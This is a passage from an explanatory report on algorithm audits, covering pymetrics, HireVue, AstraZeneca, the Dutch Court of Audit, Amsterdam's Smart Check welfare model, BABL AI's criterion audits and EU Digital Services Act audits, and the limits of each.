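A hiring program could pass these checks and still be useless for finding good employees. One that picked applicants by lottery, for example, would use no data on sex or ethnicity, and with enough applicants it would almost always satisfy the four-fifths rule. The pymetrics models did have to reach a minimum accuracy, and the one the auditors studied most closely classified 72% of players correctly. But its task was to distinguish the employer's best staff from players in general. Those employees might play differently because of their age or years in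 the trade, and a model could learn such differences without learning what makes someone good at the job.

The auditors had also agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of which groups to compare, which excluded combined groups such as Black women. According to the joint paper, pymetrics had been interested in studying these groups but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not set. Kelly Trindel, one of the paper's pymetrics authors, has written that practitioners usually default to legal definitions of fairness. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian was more critical, telling the EEOC that vendors look at guidelines like its own and "test only those things", Bloomberg Government reported in *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*.

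The audit also did not cover customised models. A client could ask pymetrics to change the groups in the fairness test or replace the four-fifths rule.

### How a narrow answer becomes a broad one

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations" they listed. Other summaries were looser. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, described the audit as a way to ensure that the tests had no disparate impact on race or gender. That goes further than the audit did, because disparate impact concerns real applicants and the auditors examined a pre-release test. A newsletter item, *Who audits the auditors*, reported that the audit had found the code "largely free of social biases", but added that nobody had checked whether the software picked the best applicants.

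These descriptions are not wildly wrong, but a job applicant who read the last one could reasonably believe that the auditors had looked for every kind of bias, when they had checked whether the company kept a specific promise that it had chosen itself. A pass is also less informative because pymetrics built its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. It is still worth having, since a vendor could easily make such a promise and write faulty code.

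The audit's narrow scope also had advantages. Pymetrics had written down what its software was supposed to do, so the auditors could reach a clear verdict in one summer. They credit much of the audit's success to that written description. A company with vaguer claims would be harder to audit and perhaps less likely to volunteer.

### ORCAA's review of HireVue

While the Northeastern team was starting work, Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA was reviewing HireVue, a larger hiring company. HireVue's software scored recorded video interviews and games, and for years some of its models had analysed candidates' faces. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about these tools, which it describes as unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

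HireVue hired ORCAA, which carried out its audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as new graduates. The software scored each candidate on eight qualities, including teamwork and adaptability, and ranked the candidates. Those at the top went on to an interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

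ORCAA's method had little in common with Northeastern's. Its staff asked HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. They arranged the concerns in an ethical matrix, discussed with HireVue which were most serious, and reviewed documents on how the company built and tested its models. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data.

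The conversations revealed a problem that the Northeastern approach might well have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, usually because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave very short answers, such as "I don't know," more often. HireVue responded by letting the software score short answers, which made the groups equally likely to get a human scorer. This did not show that the software scored short answers fairly, because HireVue had checked only that its training data contained enough of them.

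ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also investigated the scores' accuracy, but by comparing them with the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given the same candidates. If the reviewers were poor judges of adaptability, software that matched them would copy their mistakes. HireVue commissioned a separate audit of the science behind its assessments, a subject Northeastern had left out entirely. According to a summary from HireVue (2020), Richard Landers, a specialist in hiring technology, set out to compare the company's methods with best practice in industrial psychology.

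ORCAA said it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete, and warned that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" of the company's algorithms.

### The dispute over the press release

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release headed with a claim to lead the industry in ethical AI. The release quoted ORCAA's main conclusion with one change, replacing "The assessments", which meant the ready-made ones ORCAA had reviewed, with "[HireVue] assessments". The next sentence mentioned early-career candidates but called them "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one.

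Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, led the criticism. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler (2021) accused HireVue of using a narrow audit to suggest that all its products were unbiased. The audit had not covered the custom assessments that predicted job performance, which were among HireVue's most criticised products. Readers could not easily check the claim either, because HireVue only let them download the report if they agreed not to share it.

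Engler's broader argument was that algorithm auditors have weaker incentives to be rigorous than accounting firms do. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can lose its reputation and face lawsuits, but an algorithm auditor who misses discrimination will probably never hear about it, because the harm is spread across individuals who cannot see why they were rejected. The client also pays for the audit, which involves many judgement calls that the auditor could make in the client's favour. *Outsider Oversight* likewise notes clear precedent for auditors being compromised when the auditee selects or pays them.

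Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, denied misrepresenting the audit. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told The Markup that HireVue had specified the scenario in its press release and had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. Engler believed ORCAA had proposed something broader. ORCAA's report does not show which of them was right, and O'Neil declined to comment. Even if Zuloaga was right, HireVue still chose the word "representative", which contradicted its auditor.

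In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, ORCAA's Jacob Appel blamed complaints about the publicity more on the lack of legal standards for audits than on the company, and suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. Parker also wanted a standard definition of an audit. But Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field.

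Kahn (2021) was more positive in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, calling the company a pioneer and noting in *Fortune* that human recruiters are also bad at predicting who will do well. But in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier argued that without common standards, neither the HireVue report nor the pymetrics one was an audit. Carrier's organisation, ForHumanity, offers a certification course for AI auditors, so it had an interest in stricter definitions. His objection also applies more to ORCAA's review than to Northeastern's, which checked code and data against a precise criterion.

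### What became of the products

The press release also announced that HireVue had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue had made the change in March 2020, which was a month before ORCAA began its audit. Parker told VentureBeat that bad publicity and an internal review had led to the decision. Zuloaga told Kahn that non-verbal data had typically contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power. Older models kept facial analysis until their next annual review.

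The audit does seem to have prompted smaller changes. By HireVue's account, it gave candidates clearer instructions, made its scores less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, and began studying whether accents affected scores. HireVue also announced that another firm, DCI Consulting Group, began auditing HireVue's algorithms in January 2023 for bias by race, by sex and by the two combined. HireVue has since added an "AI Interviewer", which its *Speed without science is a liability* promotes to large employers as a trustworthy way to evaluate candidates.

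Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in 2022. Northeastern's findings apply only to the standard version of the software from the summer of 2020.

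## What did companies and governments learn by auditing their own systems?

The auditors of Pymetrics and HireVue each examined a defined part of the hiring software the company sold. AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, had no complete list of its AI systems when it commissioned an audit of its own use of AI in 2021. Around the same time, public bodies in the Netherlands began to examine the algorithms that help them decide who receives a pension or a rent subsidy and whom fraud investigators visit.

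### AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

In an ethics-based audit, the auditor compares what an organisation does with a set of moral principles, which may require more than the law does. AstraZeneca published its principles in November 2020, committing itself to AI that was private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and beneficial to people and society. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm spent 14 weeks checking how far the company had adopted these principles. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the findings were meant for the company's own decision-makers.

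Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They observed the company for 12 months, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate, and the researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good news. Much of what they report is unflattering, which is somewhat reassuring, but they also depended on the company for access.

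The outside auditors reviewed how the company governed AI overall, then looked more closely at selected projects. In both parts they interviewed staff and read sample documents. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Staff at AstraZeneca could not agree on what counted as AI. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would miss risky systems, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods the industry had used for years. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects at all, only large-scale analytics. The company gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. The rules did not cover an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that sorted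 patients into different arms of a clinical trial, because it affected people.

This was practical, but it produced a list of examples rather than an inventory, so the auditors relied on the business units to tell them which projects they could examine. A unit could have left out its most troubling project, either deliberately or because nobody there thought of it as AI.

The units also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients and breaches of privacy, while sales staff tended to think of money and contracts. Since each business area ran its own AI governance, the auditors had no single standard to apply. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with laws and rules the same way in every unit, but adapting the more open-ended search for risks to each one.

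The auditors also had trouble checking systems from outside suppliers. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned theirs. For one system, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." The employee had tried and failed to get it from the company's partner. If a company applies strict rules only to the systems it builds itself, its staff have a reason to send the riskiest projects to outsiders. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to put ethical requirements into their purchasing rules and contracts.

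Results were also hard to measure. Yes-or-no checklists produce figures that a company can compare from year to year, but staff can complete them without thinking. The auditors instead asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. The researchers thought the resulting discussions were the most fruitful part of the audit and concluded that metrics were mainly useful for prompting them. That may well be right for a company trying to improve, but this approach is less useful to outsiders, because two auditors could hold the same discussion and form different opinions, and later auditors would have little to compare their findings with.

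The audit took about 2,000 person-hours over 14 weeks, or roughly three or four people working full-time. Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch". About four full-time employees had also spent 2020 and 2021 introducing the company's AI rules, but when the auditors arrived, parts of the company had still never heard of the document that turned the principles into specific requirements.

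The approaching audit pushed managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to show that they followed them. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. The researchers studied the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects, so it is unknown whether any AI system became safer or fairer. They also warn that this kind of audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality but cannot establish how its systems affect people over time.

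AstraZeneca does not seem unusual. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) drew on interviews with 34 people who worked in AI ethics auditing in seven countries. It found that ethics audits tended to lack robust involvement of the people affected, measures of success and reports for outsiders.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the spending and performance of Dutch ministries and reports to parliament. When it began auditing algorithms, the government had no list of basic requirements for them, so the Court wrote its own and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court also tested whether its framework was useful, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors. In a 2021 speech, the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, described a trial on three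 algorithms.

The framework contains more than 50 questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the management of the computer systems. For example, an auditor asks whether the organisation has recorded the algorithm's purpose, whether the data represent the people the algorithm will be used on, and whether employees lose their access rights when they leave. Ethics is a fifth theme, and the Court linked ethical principles such as fairness to questions under the other four instead of writing separate ones.

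In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. The full report is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) summarises it in English. The Court excluded pilots and selected algorithms already in use. It looked for ones with large effects on the public and a high chance of careless use, so the results do not show how common problems were across the government.

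The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it controlled every risk in the framework and to supply documents as proof. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and judged how much risk remained. If a control was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. At least two auditors made each assessment, and the organisation could respond before the Court finalised it. An algorithm failed if high risk remained on any important element.

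| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Met requirements | – |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Met requirements | – |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data-sharing body | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Met requirements | – |
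| Enterprise agency | Scores the risk of Covid-19 support applications | Failed | Control of computer systems |
| Benefits department | Helps assess housing benefit | Failed | Control of computer systems |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | Control of computer systems |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No check for bias; no privacy assessment |
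| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Weak control of outsourced work |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Weak control of outsourced work; no privacy assessment |

Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements. Three of the other six failed mainly on ordinary computer administration rather than unfair treatment. Their operators could not show that only authorised employees could access or change the algorithm and its data. Such failures matter, since an unauthorised change to a pension algorithm could affect many people, but the Court had reported similar weaknesses in government computing for years.

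A supplier developed and managed the passport photo checker under a contract that contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The identity data office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The office therefore could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often. The government later explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022) that the software only checks the size and position of the head and that an official makes the final decision. But the software does this partly by detecting contrasts between pixels, so somebody still needed to test whether it worked equally well for every skin colour.

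The police algorithm learns from past crime records. If officers once patrolled certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they probably recorded more crime there, and the algorithm may send them back. The police had not checked for this. According to the government, most of the records come from reports by the public, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because the algorithm also covers drug dealing, which the police often discover themselves.

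The Court showed that the organisations had not looked for bias in either system, and concluded that it could not rule bias out. It did not measure bias itself, so this is a finding about controls, though it is easy to misquote as a finding of discrimination.

A pass could also reflect good management of an algorithm without showing that its results were accurate. The Inlichtingenbureau compares government files and alerts municipalities when, for example, a welfare recipient's records do not match. Its algorithm met the requirements, but when members of parliament asked how often the alerts were correct, the government said it had no figures on that or on how often municipalities acted on them.

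Some of the audited organisations disputed the results. The government's reply to parliament pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective, and that in most of the other cases the police had taken the measure but documented it poorly. The junior justice minister questioned why the Court considered the migration directorate's simple search tool risky or capable of bias. The Court had already called the two organisations' responses worrying. The objection about documentation has some force, because auditors who work from documents cannot easily distinguish a missing safeguard from an unrecorded one, but the police's own managers would also find an unrecorded safeguard hard to check.

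Senior technology and privacy officials, asked by the minister responsible for digital affairs, said the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. The government also began combining existing guidance into a single framework for using algorithms, and the migration directorate's ministry promised an impact assessment of the search tool.

In October 2024 the Court published a broader review of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the organisations had not assessed the risks of about half the systems and had entered only 5% in the public register of algorithms. "You can only control the risks when you know them," Irrgang told NL Times (2024). Like AstraZeneca, the Dutch state was still working out which AI systems it had. The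 review relied on what organisations reported about their own systems, so it is better evidence of gaps in their records than of how the systems performed.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has written shared guidance on auditing machine learning with its counterparts in Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of the nine Dutch algorithms it audited were far simpler than machine learning systems. It classed only the police and passport photo systems as technically complex, and both failed the audit.

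### How Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm

Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm and led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam had begun designing its own fraud-detection system, Smart Check, in 2019, and tried hard to avoid a repeat.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center carries their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports provides the technical analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

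When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

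The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that people can interpret fairly easily. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn any prejudices of the officials who carried them out.

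The city then had to decide what a fair result would look like. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model, which work out as follows for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

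The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the other, the share of flags that were wrong. Amsterdam chose the second row, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear that harm equally. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often (177 against 137).

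Even if the city had achieved equality on its own measure, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would have been flagged more often than Dutch applicants who needed none. The percentages imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants, 34% of non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have been flagged (137/403), compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants (137/530).

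In general, a model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy all of these definitions of fairness at once unless the groups have the same rate of real problems. For example, if a model flags the same share of two groups, and the same share of its flags are wrong in each, then it wrongly flags the same share of each group. But if a smaller share of one group is innocent, each innocent person in that group faces a higher risk of being flagged. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Smart Check did run into this trade-off, though. The rates of real problems are also uncertain, because they depend on officials' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

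The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, which organisations seldom do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

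To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the training data between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and errors. On the older applications, the retrained model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the city's tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

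The city had not tried to remove the bias against men, and its correction had side effects. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared worse after the change. The city's own tests could not have detected this because they had not compared parents with other applicants.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. Its criticism led the city to drop age and some other variables from the model. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to end the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model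 that treated migrants fairly on average could still disadvantage migrant women.

The city went ahead. In its entry in the national register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation.

### What happened in the live pilot

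From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened real applications, nearly 1,600 in all, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias returned with its direction reversed:

| Test | Sex more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
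| Original model, older applications | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Retrained model, older applications | Men | About equal |
| Retrained model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The system flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. For example, a hypothetical model might catch half of the applications with real problems and wrongly flag a quarter of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications have problems, it makes 250 correct flags and 125 wrong ones, so two-thirds of its flags are right. If only 100 have problems, the same model makes 50 correct flags and 225 wrong ones, so just 18% are right.

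The pilot went less badly than this example, but Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not identify a cause. The live results were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors. Recent applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or investigators may have judged women and men differently, but nobody has shown either.

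Some of the gap may also have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men, a rate 22% higher would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The actual numbers may have been different, but three months of applications were probably too few to measure the bias precisely, which was also a reason not to be confident that it had gone.

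The published accounts disagree about whether the model replaced human screening during the pilot. According to the joint article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two processes directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had to compare the model's results from the summer of 2023 with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

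Project staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, stopped the project in late November 2023 and later explained that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

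The test clearly changed Amsterdam's decision, but the city then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, an advocate for welfare recipients and a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated but had never wanted the pilot either. For critics like her, the choice between the model and the caseworkers left out a third option, investigating applicants less.

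### What documents could and could not have revealed

An auditor who applied the Dutch court's questions to Smart Check before the pilot would probably have been impressed. The city had a written purpose, an understandable model, a bias test, privacy reviews and a public register entry, much more than the police had for their crime predictions. The auditor might have found a problem when asking whether the data represented the people the algorithm would be used on. An auditor who compared the two figures, more than half and about 7%, could have predicted that Smart Check would flag too many people. But no auditor could have seen the reversed bias in the documents, and a careful trial on real but older applications had pointed in the opposite direction.

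Documents might also have exposed a problem that the journalists found only later. Privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals. When the staff repeated parts of the earlier analysis, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the retrained model did not match the city's published bias report. The differences did not change the conclusions, but better records would have let an auditor check the city's claim of fairness before the pilot started.

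Some faults never show up in a model's results. A live test of the Dutch pension algorithm would not reveal that the wrong employees could change it, and a test of AstraZeneca's purchased software would not reveal what data the supplier had used. Auditors can find such faults cheaply by reviewing documents and asking staff, if they know which systems exist.

An organisation learns from live use only if somebody records the outcomes. During Smart Check's three-month run, investigators followed up its flags and analysts compared the results by group, which is how the city learned that it did not work. The Inlichtingenbureau's algorithm was already in regular use when it passed its audit, but the government still could not tell parliament how many of its alerts were correct.

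## How was financial-style assurance applied to algorithms?

The Northeastern team, ORCAA and the Netherlands Court of Audit each judged software by different questions, so their results were hard to compare. Accountants reduce this problem by checking every company's accounts against published standards. Khoa Lam and five colleagues at BABL AI, an auditing company in Iowa, applied the same idea to algorithms in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In their method, the criterion audit, an independent auditor checks an algorithm against public criteria based on the requirements of a law or standard.

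The auditee tests the software and gives the results to the auditor, who does little testing and mainly judges whether the results are sound, much as an accountant checks accounts that a company has prepared. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification. In direct assessment, auditors run the tests themselves, as the Northeastern team did at pymetrics.

They give two reasons for preferring indirect verification. It saves work when the auditee already has internal auditors, and auditors who run their own tests may find it hard to judge those tests impartially. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. The concern about impartiality also applies to indirect verification, because an auditee has more reason than anyone to choose tests that it expects to pass.

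### The steps of a criterion audit

The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The auditee then submits documents for every criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for anything missing and forms a provisional opinion on each criterion.

Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, and checks more important evidence more thoroughly. The auditor might read official message logs to confirm that a committee did its work, or watch an employee repeat a calculation during an interview.

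The auditor then reaches a final opinion on each criterion and publishes a report. The report gives those opinions, the overall outcome and, ideally, the level of assurance and anything the audit left out. Before publication, the auditee may correct factual errors and point out serious omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

Throughout the audit, the auditor has to decide whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and whether any error in it is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the report. Lam and colleagues want auditors to know the subject, have formal training in audit procedure and follow a code of ethics. Auditors may take a fee from the auditee only under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on selling the same client other services.

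### One criterion, from wording to verdict

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, eight of them about statistics. One of the eight requires that "positive and negative outcomes of the tool shall be clearly defined". The definition can change each group's selection rate, and therefore the impact ratio.

The ranking tool in the earlier example put 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in its top 90. Its vendor, if audited, could define a positive outcome as a place in the top 90 and report an impact ratio of 0.8, while letting each employer choose its own cut-off. Under this criterion's detailed requirements, the vendor would have to justify both the definition and the cut-off. It would also have to list the settings that employers can change, give their default values and disclose which settings it used in its analysis.

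The vendor submits a user manual, which gives 90 as the default cut-off, and a table of results. At the auditor's request, an employee repeats the calculation on screen and gets 0.8 again, so the figure is correct. The auditor then asks how employers have set the tool and learns that most changed the cut-off to 20. The vendor's definition is clear, but the vendor cannot justify it because it doesn't match how employers use the tool. The auditor marks the criterion as not met. A system must meet all the criteria, so the tool fails the audit even though its ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule.

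The vendor could repeat its analysis with a cut-off of 20. If the top 20 contains 14 men and six women, the impact ratio is 0.43. The vendor would now meet this criterion, although its result looks much worse. A separate requirement covers ratios below 0.8, but the vendor only has to justify why the group is at a disadvantage, so a tool with a ratio of 0.43 could pass if the auditor accepted the vendor's reasons. Passing shows that the vendor analysed bias properly, not that the tool has little bias.

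The criteria also require the vendor to show how uncertain its ratios are. For example, a ratio of 0.8 from 100 men and 100 women is compatible with a true ratio between about 0.59 and 1.09, by a standard calculation. Reporting only the 0.8 would make the result look far more precise than it is.

### Why statistics were not enough

Local Law 144 requires little more from an audit than impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. Lam and colleagues thought these ratios could be unreliable unless somebody at the company was responsible for them and had considered how the tool might harm people, so they added three criteria on governance and three on risk assessment.

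For governance, the company must make a person or committee accountable for bias, define their duties and show that they carried out those duties before the audit started. That person or committee must also have real influence over changes to the product. The ranking tool's vendor would fail if its ethics committee had never met or if the sales director could ignore it.

The risk assessment must be less than a year old when the auditor issues the report. It must cover biases that could enter at each stage of the system's life, from the viewpoints of several affected groups. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, with recruiters much more likely to contact people on the first page. An auditor who reads about this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the statistics, because a ratio calculated from the whole list could miss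 the effect.

This example is a good argument for looking beyond the ratios. However, the paper doesn't report results from actual audits, so it is unclear how often the six extra criteria reveal problems that don't show up in the statistics. The law doesn't require these criteria, and a vendor who dislikes them can hire a less demanding auditor. Lam and colleagues warn about this practice, known in finance as opinion shopping. They admit that an auditing firm with strict independence rules can lose business to competitors that follow only the legal minimum.

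### From university research to audit firms

Three of the six BABL AI authors, Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, published the relevancy matrix in 2021. The 2024 paper lists all three at both the University of Iowa and BABL AI. The company had used the new framework for audits under Local Law 144 since 2022, and its public reports cover hiring software from Eightfold AI and RippleMatch.

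The criterion audit replaces much of the matrix's open-ended judgement with conditions that a firm can check in the same way for many clients. Lam and colleagues count this as a benefit because an organisation may rely on dozens or even hundreds of algorithms. They acknowledge that their company, BABL AI, profits if audits become common. Their framework calls for trained and accredited auditors, and BABL AI runs one of the training programmes they cite.

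Other researchers also became auditors. Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama of University College London founded Holistic AI, and Gemma Galdon Clavell, who had studied the social effects of surveillance technology, founded Eticas in Barcelona. Researchers who become auditors bring useful expertise, but they also come to depend on clients. A university team can publish an unwelcome result and move on to another subject, but a firm that does so may put off the companies it needs as future customers.

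### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has made audits compulsory for a different group of companies. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 37 requires each of these services to have an independent audit at least once a year.

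The platform chooses, hires and pays its auditor. Google (2025), in its reply to its auditor, describes the audit as one each service must undergo "at its own expense". Platforms must publish the report within three months, and regulators can use it in their supervision, according to a summary from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The audits cover much more than algorithms. In the first round, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The obligations include handling complaints promptly and labeling advertisements. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, provides for three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)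 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires reasonable assurance for a positive conclusion. This is the higher of the two levels of assurance used in finance.

Auditors reach a conclusion on each obligation and normally give an overall opinion as well. One negative conclusion generally makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one obligation in a hundred therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails ninety, so the separate conclusions are much more informative.

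### How auditors examine recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors their recommenders use, and to give users ways to influence those factors. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user.

To check a video app, for example, an auditor might compare its public explanation with its internal documents, then switch off profiling and see whether the feed stops responding to what the user has watched. Auditors call this substantive testing because it examines the result directly. They can instead test controls, which are the company's own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found no platform in the 2025 audits whose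 recommender controls were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

No platform received a negative conclusion on these two articles in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the obligation. The main remaining complaint was that platforms did not explain how much weight each factor carried.

A recommender can meet both articles and still harm people. For example, an app may accurately explain that it favours videos people watch to the end, yet keep showing a depressed teenager videos about self-harm. Articles 34 and 35 address this kind of problem by requiring the largest services to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their designs and algorithms create, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate.

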